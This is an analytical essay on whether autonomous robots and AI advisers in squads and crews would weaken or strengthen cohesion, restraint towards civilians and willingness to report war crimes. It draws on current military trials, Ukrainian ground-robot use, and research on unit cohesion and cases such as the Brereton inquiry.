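# Effects of machine teammates on cohesion, moral restraint and responsibility in human military units

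## What is a machine teammate, and what holds a combat unit together?

Soldiers fight in small groups: a squad of about ten, a vehicle crew of three or four, a platoon of thirty or forty. Since the Second World War, military sociologists have traced much of what soldiers do under fire to the ties inside these groups. A soldier who might run if alone stays because the others are nearby. They can also stop a soldier from beating a prisoner, or keep quiet if it happens. Armies have begun to add machines to these groups. Robots now scout, carry ammunition, bring back the wounded and clear lanes through minefields, and some shoot.

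A mixed unit is a squad, crew or platoon made up of humans and machine teammates. The question is whether the machines weaken or strengthen the bonds between the humans, their restraint (the deliberate limiting of violence, above all towards civilians, prisoners and the wounded), and their readiness to report wrongdoing and take responsibility for it. No study has followed misconduct in real mixed units. The evidence comes from soldiers in war, experiments with soldiers and cadets, and laboratory studies of civilians, and a finding from one setting may not apply to another. The oldest evidence, research on why soldiers fight, rests mostly on what soldiers and prisoners of war told researchers about units without machine teammates.

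### Tools, remote-controlled robots, teammates and advisers

A machine teammate is a robot or AI agent that does part of a unit's task with some autonomy and adjusts to the humans beside it. A tool does only what its operator steers it to do, however sophisticated its electronics. Seck (2026), in *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks, breach razor wire*, reported a plain example of tool use in the US Army's 101st Airborne Division. One officer wanted the Army to treat drones like ammunition and estimated that a brigade in sustained combat would need 1,000 to 1,500 of them a week.

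A teleoperated robot is also a tool in this sense, because a human drives it and fires its weapon from a distance, but it stands where a soldier would otherwise have to stand. In the summer of 2025 a single Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun defended a road intersection for 45 days against repeated Russian attacks. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that aerial drones watched the approaches and passed targeting data to the robot's remote operator. The Ukrainian corps called this a fully robotic defence, which is misleading because, although only the robot stood at the intersection, people were fighting remotely.

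The nearest current example of a machine teammate comes from Fort Knox, Kentucky, where four off-road vehicles searched for targets in a demonstration on 15 October 2026 (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*). Their software came from RACER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that teaches vehicles to cross rough country without a driver. One vehicle climbed a hill, guided by satellite imagery, while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away. One operator supervised all four vehicles and could review what they had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it.

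Even this is limited teamwork. The vehicles paused for a human judgement, but the humans they were adjusting to were mostly elsewhere, because US European Command had asked for the demonstration to see whether machines could go ahead of the troops.

An AI adviser sorts information and makes recommendations, and humans decide whether to act on them. St Clair (2025) reported in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* that troops shared targeting data through the Maven Smart System during Scarlet Dragon, an exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in December 2025. Maven is software that combines data from many sensors and helps a staff find possible targets in it.

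Most real systems fall somewhere on a continuum between these categories. Air forces have probably thought hardest about the most autonomous end. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes plans for armed drones that fly beside a crewed fighter, with up to five drones per jet. The pilot would not steer them but might give standing instructions to fly in some direction and search for certain kinds of object, and could take over a drone's controls if necessary. A former US Air Force Secretary compared the pilot to a quarterback calling plays. According to Enemark, no government has publicly advocated handing a weapon system's functions over to AI completely. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy for "context-appropriate human involvement". Both phrases leave much to whoever decides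 what is appropriate.

### What the machines do now, and what humans still decide

Breaching is among the worst jobs in land warfare because engineers have to open a lane through wire and mines, often under fire. In August 2026 the US Army's 20th Engineer Brigade spent nearly two weeks at Fort Bragg trying to get people out of that lane. "Gone are the days of a soldier running with a grapnel hook," its commander, Colonel Jeff Burges, said in Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026). *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), the Army's own account, describes how soldiers built digital routes and dispatched trucks, which then carried out the breach. One platform fired a rocket-assisted line charge, a long string of explosive that lands across the obstacle and blows a path through it. A turret tracked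 hostile drones by sound and sight, but a human had to authorise it to fire.

By the definition above, those trucks are close to the tool end because they followed routes that soldiers had drawn. Other Army vehicles choose more for themselves. U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* described combat engineers at Fort Hood, Texas, giving their vehicle a location and letting it find its own way there. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reported that RACER's software needs neither GPS nor a mapped route. In November 2025, soldiers at the National Training Center in California sent vehicles with this software on long-range reconnaissance against other US troops in a live exercise, a job human scouts would normally do. So some soldiers have worked with something like a machine teammate, but in training, for short periods and without an enemy trying to kill them.

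Ukraine is the reverse case, with many machines in a real war but little autonomy. The defence ministry counted 7,511 missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most of them delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded. According to a commentary from the research organisation RAND, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), these vehicles are mostly remotely operated, and their autonomy is limited to narrow tasks such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. Self-driving over broken ground takes computing power that is either expensive to carry on board or reached through a link that the enemy can jam.

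A few units specialise in attack. NC13, part of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, grew out of the platoon behind the 45-day defence. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, a former assault soldier, gave an interview to Tucha (2026) for *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. In nine months, by the unit's own count, NC13 carried out more than 60 assault and special operations with robots and 103 sabotage missions behind Russian positions. It also says that it has saved 6,000 lives, but Zinkevych explained that this figure counts the people whom robots replaced. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sent two explosive ground drones instead. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the figure is more useful as a measure of how many human places in assaults the robots have taken than of lives saved.

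In early November 2026 the corps went further and attacked Russian positions near Lyman with 28 ground robots and no infantry. *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, stressed that humans controlled the vehicles remotely and that the attackers lost nobody. Russian drones defeated the assault, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

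Soldiers are still needed even when such attacks succeed. Most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them, according to a report in Deccan Herald, and when robots clear a trench, troops must go forward to hold it or at least to change the batteries. A robot also can't clear a building the way an infantry team can, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from a visit to NC13 that ran in The Jerusalem Post. The corps nevertheless wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026.

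The machines that have displaced infantry in war are mainly remote-controlled, while those closest to being teammates have mainly appeared in trials. The US Army intends to close this gap. In October 2026 it ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). American generals have long said they mean to limit the role of machines. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, wanted robots to make first contact with the enemy and humans to keep "ethical decision-making in combat", according to *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023). Rainey's deputy wondered whether robots might be something like working dogs.

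### Why soldiers keep fighting

When a machine takes a soldier's place, what the unit loses depends on what that soldier did for the others besides shooting. In a classic 1948 study, the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used interviews with prisoners to examine why so many German soldiers had gone on fighting when their country had plainly lost the war. They concluded that Nazi conviction had sustained the army's tenacity "only to a very slight extent" (quoted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016). They mainly credited the primary group, the handful of men whom a soldier lived with and knew personally. As long as that group fed and sheltered its members, gave them affection and esteem, and kept their dealings with authority tolerable, they put its survival ahead of their own fear. When the group broke up, they surrendered much more readily.

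The evidence may understate the role of politics, because prisoners talking to the winning side had good reasons to play down their own. Shils and Janowitz did find devotion to Hitler as a secondary motive.

American research pointed the same way, although less firmly than its reputation suggests. For *The American Soldier* (1949), the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and a large team surveyed US troops during the war. They asked combat infantrymen what had been most important in making them want to keep going. The most common answer was to get the war over and go home. Solidarity with the group came second, given by only about 14 per cent of enlisted men. Support for it was stronger when men were asked what had helped when things got tough, and the thought of not letting the other men down came second only to prayer. Few answers mentioned patriotism or war aims. These results suggest that comrades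 mattered more than the cause, but they don't show that most men fought for their comrades.

The most famous claim from the period is unreliable. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist turned army historian, wrote that only about 15 to 25 per cent of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action. He said the figure came from interviewing whole companies soon after they had fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller looked for the data and found no sign that Marshall had compiled any. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews did not remember any question about who had fired.

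The ratio therefore can't be used as evidence. Marshall's other observation, that what keeps an infantryman going is "the near presence or the presumed presence of a comrade", doesn't depend on it. It is one experienced observer's judgement, and it fits what Stouffer's infantrymen reported. The word "presumed" is relevant to robots because it suggests that a soldier needs to believe a comrade is near more than to see one.

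Studies of later wars complicated the idea of comradeship without displacing it. The sociologist Roger Little lived with an American rifle company in Korea for several months and found that soldiers depended on "buddies", often just one other man. They chose one another because they shared a position of risk. Charles Moskos found the same close ties in Vietnam, but argued that soldiers looked after each other largely because each wanted to survive and needed the others for it. The great strength of this evidence is that it comes from soldiers in war or just out of it, but hardly any of it compares close-knit units with loose ones to see which fought better.

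*Why They Fight* (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003), a US Army War College study of the invasion of Iraq, is the fullest recent statement of the traditional view. The researchers put Stouffer's question to more than 30 Iraqi prisoners of war and to more than 40 American soldiers and marines around Baghdad and Al Hillah. Most of the Americans had just spent three weeks in continuous contact with the enemy. The researchers also questioned over a dozen journalists who had travelled with Army units. Almost all the Iraqis said that they had fought out of fear of the Baath Party, whose agents jailed or beat deserters. They felt little for the men in their squads and were loyal to their tribe or region. The Americans most often said that they had fought for their buddies, although many also spoke of freeing the Iraqi people, which was unexpected given earlier studies.

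Wong and colleagues saw friendship as having two effects on soldiers. It made each soldier feel a heavy responsibility not to fail the rest. One private, the lowest-ranking on an armoured vehicle, talked of not wanting to let anyone down. Friendship also let soldiers who trusted others to watch the rear stop worrying about their own safety and concentrate on driving or shooting. The soldiers insisted that this trust meant believing the others cared whether they lived, as well as believing they were competent.

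These ties took weeks or months to form, and boredom played a surprisingly large part. Two people who spend a month eighteen inches apart in a fighting hole talk about their families because there is nothing else to do. The journalists also got close to the soldiers, though they added no fighting power. One journalist attributed this to facing the same threats, going through the hardships without complaint and helping where possible.

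The comparison with the Iraqis has two weaknesses. A lack of friendship is only one of several possible reasons the Iraqi units collapsed, because they were badly led, far below strength and under a regime that terrorised its own soldiers. Soldiers who have just won together are also likely to think well of each other, so the winners' friendship may partly be a result of their victory.

### Friendship or a shared job?

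By the time of the Iraq study, a number of social scientists thought the whole tradition had confused two things. In a 1993 RAND report, the psychologist Robert MacCoun distinguished social cohesion, the liking and emotional closeness between members of a unit, from task cohesion, their shared commitment to a goal that needs their joint effort. A crew can have either without the other, since old friends may no longer care about the mission and people who can't stand each other may still operate a gun very well. MacCoun argued that task cohesion is associated with good performance and that social cohesion has little to do with it. Closeness can also do harm when friends agree too easily or protect one another against the organisation. The US Army in Vietnam recorded nearly 800 cases of "fragging", attacks by soldiers on their own superiors, and some critics thought tightly bonded groups played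 a part.

The debate over whether friendship matters in combat was heated partly because it had become a question about who could serve. The Pentagon at the time justified its restrictions on gay service members by saying that their presence would damage unit cohesion. These political stakes do not make either side wrong.

In 2006 MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin criticised the Iraq study in the journal *Armed Forces & Society*. They objected that soldiers' own explanations, given afterwards, can't show what caused them to fight, and that interviews can't settle the old question without a measure of performance or a comparison between units. Earlier research also favoured task cohesion. A 1994 meta-analysis by the psychologists Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper pooled 49 studies of small groups and found that commitment to the task accounted for the link between cohesion and performance,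 with liking adding little. It also found that success seemed to produce cohesion more than cohesion produced success. Thomas Kolditz and Leonard Wong replied to the criticism in the same issue, and Kolditz called for research in settings where people's lives are at risk. His point has some force, because few of the groups in the pooled studies had ever been under fire, and dislike within a sports team, for example, puts its members in little danger.

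The Iraq interviews come from people who had been at war, but they can't show whether the feelings those people described caused their behavior. The pooled studies separate the two kinds of cohesion well, but mostly in groups with little at stake. I think MacCoun has the stronger case on ordinary performance, but it's still unclear whether friendship matters more as danger rises.

The sociologist Anthony King drew another answer from the professional armies of the last few decades. After studying training in Britain's Royal Marines, he argued in 2006 that units hold together through drill and communication. Soldiers rehearse the same movements and words of command until each knows what the others will do, so they can act together in battle whether or not they are friends. Guy Siebold, who had spent years measuring cohesion for the US Army, replied in 2007 that King had mistaken one activity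 of a cohesive group for the essence of cohesion. Siebold thought the essence was trust, together with the capacity to work as a team. Soldiers build that trust with their peers, their immediate leaders and the larger organisation around them.

King replied the same year and later developed the point in *The Combat Soldier* (2013). He argues that the conscript armies of the twentieth century relied on comradeship and appeals to manhood because they trained their infantry badly, while professionals can trust a stranger who has mastered the same drills. Research on the Second Intifada by Uzi Ben-Shalom, Zeev Lehrer and Eyal Ben-Ari gives this some support. They found that Israeli units assembled at short notice from different parent formations worked well enough. King and Siebold differ less than their exchange suggests, since people also become friends by rehearsing together for months. They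 disagree about soldiers who have mastered the same drills but don't know each other.

The historian Omer Bartov challenged this tradition using the army it was first based on, the German army. In *Hitler's Army* (1991), he studied divisions on the Eastern Front, where most German soldiers fought, and found losses so heavy that the primary groups Shils and Janowitz described could not have lasted. Companies lost and replaced almost all their men, sometimes more than once in a year, yet the soldiers kept fighting. Bartov attributed this mainly to savage discipline, under which the army executed some 15,000 of its own soldiers, and to years of indoctrination that had taught the men to see the enemy as less than human. Loyalty to the men in the squad gave way to loyalty to an imagined community of race and nation.

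Christoph Rass studied one infantry division closely and found more continuity than Bartov had, partly because men who recovered from wounds often returned to their old units. Thomas Kühne suggested that comradeship was a norm that soldiers carried with them, so survivors and replacements could treat each other as comrades within days. Either account would support a version of the primary group, but not the picture of a stable circle of old friends.

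### When a machine takes someone's place

If King is right, a squad should lose little when a robot replaces a soldier, provided that the robot keeps its part of the drill. That condition is hard to meet. Drill works because each soldier can predict the others without looking, and a vehicle that halts halfway up a hill for reasons that nobody nearby can see is not predictable in that way. Practice would help. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes the Army's first course for leaders of formations with robots, a three-week pilot held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 2026. MacCoun's account leads to a similar conclusion. A robot has no commitment to the goal, but the humans around it can keep theirs, and a machine that makes the job achievable may even strengthen that commitment if success increases cohesion.

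If friendship holds a unit together, replacing soldiers with machines causes a large loss, which grows faster than the number of soldiers replaced. A squad of nine contains 36 possible pairs of people. If machines take three of the places, the one-third share that Ukraine's Third Army Corps has in mind for its front line, the remaining six people make only 15 pairs, so well over half of the possible friendships are gone. A planner who counts rifles and a sociologist who counts ties could therefore disagree about how much the squad had changed. This arithmetic is crude, since pairs differ, smaller groups can be closer, and Little's riflemen often needed only one buddy.

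Wong and colleagues gave friendship two roles, and a machine would also suit one better than the other. It might well take over some of the work of watching soldiers' backs, at least for those who can trust its sensors. It is much harder to see how anyone could dread letting a machine down. The NC13 report in The Jerusalem Post included the view that a robot is "a hunk of iron", for which "we don't need to feel". On Moskos's theory, that need not matter. If soldiers value comrades mainly as a means of staying alive, a robot that keeps them alive is a fair substitute, although it gives them no reason to risk anything in return.

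None of these writers had to consider remote control, where the human whom the robot replaces often still takes part in the war. NC13's operators sit together in a command centre and talk over Discord, in an atmosphere that Reuters likened to a gaming club. They may be good friends, but they don't share the danger of the infantry who go forward to hold the trench. Shared danger made soldiers buddies in Korea and won over the soldiers whom the journalists rode with in Iraq.

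Bartov's account implies that an army can keep fighting after its small groups have been destroyed, so a few machines in a squad should not much affect whether the human soldiers keep shooting. But terror from above and hatred of the enemy kept the German army fighting on the Eastern Front, and that army murdered civilians and prisoners in enormous numbers. Even if soldiers can fight without friendship, they may still need it, or something else, to restrain their violence.

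## When does loyalty to comrades restrain soldiers, and when does it silence them?

Peer accountability means that members of a unit watch, correct and, if need be, report one another. Every human unit has some of it. To judge how machine teammates affect it, we need to know how strong it was before they came, and soldiers' own answers suggest it was fairly weak.

Because unreported abuses are missing from the statistics, researchers have mostly asked soldiers what they would do or what they have seen, and have learned about the worst cases from investigations years later.

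### What comrades think of a strike

The most direct evidence that comrades restrain one another comes from soldiers' answers to questions about an imaginary operation. The political scientist Andrew Bell studied 409 members of the Australian Army and 1,030 members of the Philippine Army for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) reported the results.

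Bell asked soldiers to advise their commander on whether to strike a valuable target, a bomb-maker in a residential area, when civilian casualties were likely. One group got no further information. Another read that the unit's legal officer thought the strike would violate international humanitarian law. A third read that most of the unit thought the strike unethical, and a fourth read both objections.

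Terry and McQuinn chart the Australian averages on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" but give no scores. The Cove, an Australian Army website, described the results in words. Without further information, most respondents favoured the strike. The legal officer's objection reduced support, and the comrades' objection left respondents about indifferent on average. The average turned against the strike only when both objected, most clearly among officers. Comrades seem to have moved opinion at least as far as the lawyer did, though this can't be confirmed without the scores. Officers responded more than other ranks to both kinds of objection, which is a little discouraging because most soldiers who will serve alongside machine teammates are not officers.

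Bell also varied the share of comrades who objected to an operation that would cause heavy civilian casualties, setting it at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the group. In both armies the objections shifted soldiers towards restraint, but the effect grew more slowly once half the group objected. Terry and McQuinn concluded that an army doesn't have to convince everyone, since half a unit or fewer can make the rest think about civilians.

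Half of an all-human squad of nine is four or five people. If machines fill three of the places and soldiers count only the humans, half is three people. The smaller human group might therefore swing more easily, towards restraint or away from it, but nobody has tested this.

These experiments measure influence in only one direction, because the comrades in the published versions always objected to the strike and never urged it. Soldiers taking the survey also knew what their comrades thought, whereas in a real unit they would have to guess, and those who object silently look as if they agree. If about equal numbers read each version, only about a hundred Australians read any one of them. The soldiers were also filling in a questionnaire and had not just seen a friend killed.

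Terry and McQuinn also distinguish three reasons a soldier might follow a norm. Some soldiers calculate that they will be punished or rewarded, some conform to what the group expects, and some have made the norm part of who they are. The Australian and Philippine soldiers reported that the threat of punishment under military law influenced them, officers especially, but informal norms and "army values" influenced them more. A soldier who has absorbed the norm should show the same restraint next to a robot as next to a friend, while the restraint of one who conforms to the group depends on who else is in it.

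### How many soldiers would report a comrade?

Willingness to report is the share of soldiers who say in a survey that they would report a comrade's misconduct. The best-known figures come from the war in Iraq. In 2006 an Army medical team, the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines deployed there, as Sun Journal reported. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. The Army repeated the questions in 2007.

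In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compare the soldiers' answers for the two years. They also surveyed one brigade before and after a training programme, and the last two columns of the table give its answers. Each figure is the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed that they would report a member of their unit.

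| Would report a comrade for | Army, 2006 (1,320) | Army, 2007 (2,195) | One brigade, before training (397) | Same brigade, after training (421) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreating a non-combatant | 36 | 34 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44 | 41 | 41.6 | 64.4 |
| Stealing from a non-combatant | 38 | 34 | 36.8 | 61.6 |
| Needlessly destroying private property | 31 | 30 | 33.0 | 59.4 |
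| Violating the rules of engagement | 36 | 35 | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Not following general orders | 37 | 35 | 39.3 | 60.8 |

Willingness to report a comrade was low and varied little with the offence. In 2006, 44 per cent said they would report one for injuring or killing an innocent person, and 37 per cent for breaking general orders, which are standing rules on matters such as alcohol. The scale had a middle point, so the 56 per cent who did not say they would report an injury or killing include everyone who was undecided, as well as those who would not report it.

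Officials and journalists often quote a higher figure from the same year. A Pentagon legal panel, quoted in Time's *If War Is Hell…*, wrote that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark, 2009), a Marine officer's thesis, reproduces a slide with the 55 per cent figure from an April 2007 briefing to the Marine Corps commandant, so the figure is not a journalist's error.

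Yet Warner and colleagues count 581 of the 1,320 soldiers, or 44 per cent. Differences in rank don't seem to account for the gap between 44 and 55 per cent. When the Army recalculated the 2006 answers for junior enlisted men nine months into a deployment, it got 45.5 per cent (Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V*, 2008). Missing answers might explain the gap, because if about a fifth of the soldiers skipped the question, the same 581 would be 55 per cent of those who answered, but the only support for this is that the arithmetic fits. The 44 per cent is the safer baseline because it comes with a count, and the Marines' 40 per cent may not be comparable with it.

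Willingness to report also fell slightly between the two surveys. By the recalculated figures, the share who would report a killing fell from 45.5 to 41.2 per cent, and the share who would report theft fell from 38.9 to 34.8. The other changes were small enough to be chance. Over the same year, morale rose and soldiers gave higher ratings to their units' cohesion, readiness and leadership. The Army's researchers were not surprised, because they thought reporting a comrade "almost certainly runs counter to the strong sense of bonding" in a deployed unit. Two surveys a year apart can't show that closer units report less, but the results are consistent with that.

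The researchers also held twelve focus groups with 53 soldiers in the autumn of 2007. Some said that fear of an investigation made people hesitate in the second they had to decide whether to shoot. Anyone who believes that has a reason to keep quiet that has little to do with friendship, because reporting leads to an investigation.

### What people say and what they do

Fewer people report wrongdoing than say they would. In a 2012 laboratory study in Amsterdam, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange asked students to write a message persuading others to join a plainly harmful experiment. About 9 per cent reported the request to an ethics committee, as all of them could have done. When the researchers described the situation to other students, about 65 per cent predicted that they would report it. The students asked to write the message were civilians dealing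 with a stranger, and they had no comrade to protect and no career at stake.

Armies rarely know both how often misconduct happens and how often soldiers report it, but the US Army has something close for sexual harassment. Between January 2021 and January 2023, soldiers described harassing behaviour in their units in 4,600 of some 27,000 responses to anonymous surveys. According to *Small Fraction of Soldiers Experiencing Sexual Harassment Filed Complaints, Pentagon Watchdog Finds* (2024), only 73 complaints followed, fewer than two for every hundred of those responses. This is a rough guide to how often soldiers report violence against civilians, because harassment victims belong to the unit and have a strong reason to want the behaviour stopped, while a murdered civilian's family usually has no access to a complaints office.

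Soldiers have reason to be cautious about reporting abuse. In research from 2014 and 2015 summarised by RAND, between 54.5 and 62 per cent of servicewomen who officially reported a sexual assault believed they had suffered retaliation. The retaliation could be social or professional, and some women faced punishment for offences connected with the assault. The political scientists Elisabeth Wood and Nathaniel Toppelberg, whose work Terry and McQuinn cite, found that informal norms in the US military trivialise sexual assault and condone retaliation against those who report it.

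Fatigue makes soldiers less likely to act as they intend. Australia's Royal Military College kept cadets short of sleep and food during a week-long exercise, and instructors then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along. The cadets were shocked when the instructors later played them anonymised recordings, and said the experience had taught them more than anything else about the need for firm moral standards before battle. The exercise had no rested group for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to exhaustion. But soldiers who answer a questionnaire while rested probably overestimate how well they would behave in such conditions.

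### Ninety minutes with one's own leaders

Soldiers' willingness to report can change. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the commanding general of one American division in Iraq ordered ethics training. A team led by the division's psychiatrist, Christopher Warner, developed the training with lawyers, chaplains and other staff.

Many soldiers had dismissed ordinary slide briefings, so the team had leaders do the teaching. Senior commanders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the lowest ranks. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups who served together watched film clips, including a village search from *Platoon*, and discussed them from a script. The part on reporting addressed a worry soldiers had voiced in the focus groups by explaining that an investigation can establish that soldiers acted properly as well as uncover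 wrongdoing.

The brigade of about 3,500 soldiers that Warner's team evaluated received the training between 11 December 2007 and 30 January 2008. The team compared 397 soldiers who had answered the Army's survey in August 2007 with 421 who answered about three months after the training. The share willing to report mistreatment of a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The share who admitted to damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who admitted to insulting or cursing at non-combatants fell from 29.7 to 20.7 per cent. Approval of torture to save a comrade's life fell from 38.8 to 27.3 per cent. The share who admitted to hitting or kicking a non-combatant fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

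Soldiers may also have become more willing to step in. Before the training, 34 soldiers had seen a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant and 20 had stopped one from doing so. Afterwards, 12 had seen such mistreatment and 12 had stopped it. The survey doesn't show whether the same people gave both answers, and the numbers are very small. Warner and colleagues do not compare the answers to the two questions.

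The study is the strongest evidence from a war zone that leaders can strengthen peer accountability, but it has serious weaknesses. The two anonymous surveys sampled different soldiers, so the study could not track changes in individuals. It also had no untrained brigade for comparison. All the data are self-reported, and soldiers whose own leaders have just told them to report wrongdoing know which answers are expected. This may explain some of the fall in admitted abuse and some of the rise in willingness to report.

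The timing of the second survey may also explain some of the improvement. It took place about eleven months into a fifteen-month tour, around the start of the last four months, when the Army's 2007 survey found that reports of unethical behaviour improve. Warner and colleagues argue that experience alone can't explain the improvement, because across the whole Army survey soldiers with longer in Iraq behaved worse and were less willing to report. The trained soldiers had also seen more combat by several measures, which should have made their answers worse, because combat exposure was the strongest predictor of mistreatment in the data.

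Even if half of the 23-point rise in willingness to report was not real, the rest is far larger than the change between 2006 and 2007. Any comparison of mixed units with all-human ones would therefore need leaders who had said the same things about civilians. Otherwise a difference between two commanders could be mistaken for an effect of the robots. The comparison would also need many soldiers, because even with about 400 in each group, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be chance. With two platoons of forty, a difference of twenty points could be.

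Data on recorded conduct, rather than attitudes, offer some independent support for training. Bell compared US units in Iraq and Afghanistan and found that those whose officers had more intensive training in restraint committed less violence against civilians, even after allowing for the officers' ability as combat leaders. However, officers who receive more training may differ in other ways.

### How units hide crimes

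Soldiers may also stay silent for reasons other than loyalty. According to the Pentagon panel, they may feel that what they did was justified, fear for their careers or not know that they have to report it. Some soldiers deny causing harm because they don't know they caused it. Brigadier General Gary Volesky told the panel about a unit in Afghanistan that dismissed a report of an injured civilian because its soldiers had been four blocks away. When they walked the ground, they found that a bullet had ricocheted that far.

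In the Iraqi town of Haditha, by contrast, Marines killed 24 civilians, including children, after a roadside bomb killed a fellow Marine in November 2005. The battalion commander failed to report the events accurately or promptly, and prosecutors alleged that he also failed to investigate them. The squad leader pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty, which carried a maximum of three months' confinement. The panel wanted heavier penalties.

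Terry and McQuinn quote a book about Australian soldiers that describes comrades in such cases as "protecting one another from the system". The same comrades can restrain a soldier before the act and hide it afterwards. They also note that the bonds are especially strong in special forces, whose small units operate far from other troops.

Two years later Australia published the findings of an inquiry into its special forces in Afghanistan, led by Paul Brereton, a judge and major general in the Army Reserve. The Brereton report found credible information that members of these forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, and it implicated 25 current or former personnel as principals or accessories. Brereton concluded that none of the killings happened in the heat of battle, and that in every case the soldiers knew or should have known that the person was not a combatant. Credible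 information is a lower standard than criminal proof, but the inquiry lasted four years and heard from hundreds of witnesses.

The report described how some patrol commanders, usually corporals or sergeants, required new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. Soldiers called this "blooding". They then laid weapons or radios, known as "throwdowns", beside the body and agreed on a cover story. A newcomer who had taken part could hardly report the patrol commander without confessing to murder. Newcomers also depended on the patrol commander for their place in the unit and their careers. Brereton found that the patrol commanders had concealed the killings from more senior officers, who nevertheless bore moral responsibility for what happened under their command.

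Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan* described a "paradox of rank", in which junior non-commissioned officers influence the lowest-ranking soldiers most but are themselves more resistant to norms of restraint. In a normal unit, this is a reason to train sergeants more intensively. In the patrols that Brereton described, the person a young soldier most wanted to impress was the one giving the unlawful order.

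### When a crime creates the bond

"Blooding" also suggests that loyalty can result from a crime as well as conceal it. The political scientist Dara Kay Cohen found that in civil wars, armed groups that abducted or press-ganged their fighters were more likely to commit rape on a large scale. Such recruits start out as strangers with good reason to fear and distrust each other. Cohen, who interviewed former fighters in Sierra Leone, argues that gang rape created loyalty and esteem among recruits because taking part proved that they belonged.

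Cohen's account explains why the perpetrators so often acted in groups, without assuming that a commander ordered the crime. But violent groups don't necessarily need such rituals. Elisabeth Wood has shown that Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers rarely used sexual violence, though they committed many other atrocities against civilians. Unlike kidnapped recruits, professional soldiers also have months of shared training to bond before they reach a war. The closest parallel in professional armies is probably hazing, the humiliating initiation of newcomers that is supposed to make them part of the group. Australia held eleven formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing.

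But neither kidnapping nor initiation is necessary. In July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans, went to the Polish village of Józefów with orders to kill its Jews. Before the shooting, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day.

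In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the massacre from West German interrogations from the 1960s. He estimated that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or gave up. He attributed much of the others' compliance to conformity. A man who refused left an unpleasant job to his comrades and risked looking as if he thought himself better than them. Most of those who got out of the shooting therefore said they were too weak, and few said it was wrong. As a result, their comrades rarely heard the moral objection that, in Bell's experiments, moved opinion towards restraint.

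Daniel Goldhagen, working from many of the same records, argued in 1996 that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews. Their testimony can't fully settle the question, because men under investigation for murder had good reason to present themselves as reluctant. Conformity explains well why a reluctant man might join in, but it takes ideology, orders or both to explain why the group expected him to kill. The men were also police reservists who faced no armed enemy that morning, so they weren't bound together by fear of dying or the need for covering fire.

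### Which way loyalty pulls

The American ethics training listed high unit cohesion as a protection against misconduct and poor cohesion as a warning sign. The Army's survey team, studying the same war, named cohesion as a reason soldiers don't report misconduct. Both can be right, because a close unit may commit fewer abuses and also report a smaller share of them. A unit of humans and machines with weaker human bonds might therefore commit more abuses and also report more of them, so a rise in complaints alone would not show whether its conduct had improved.

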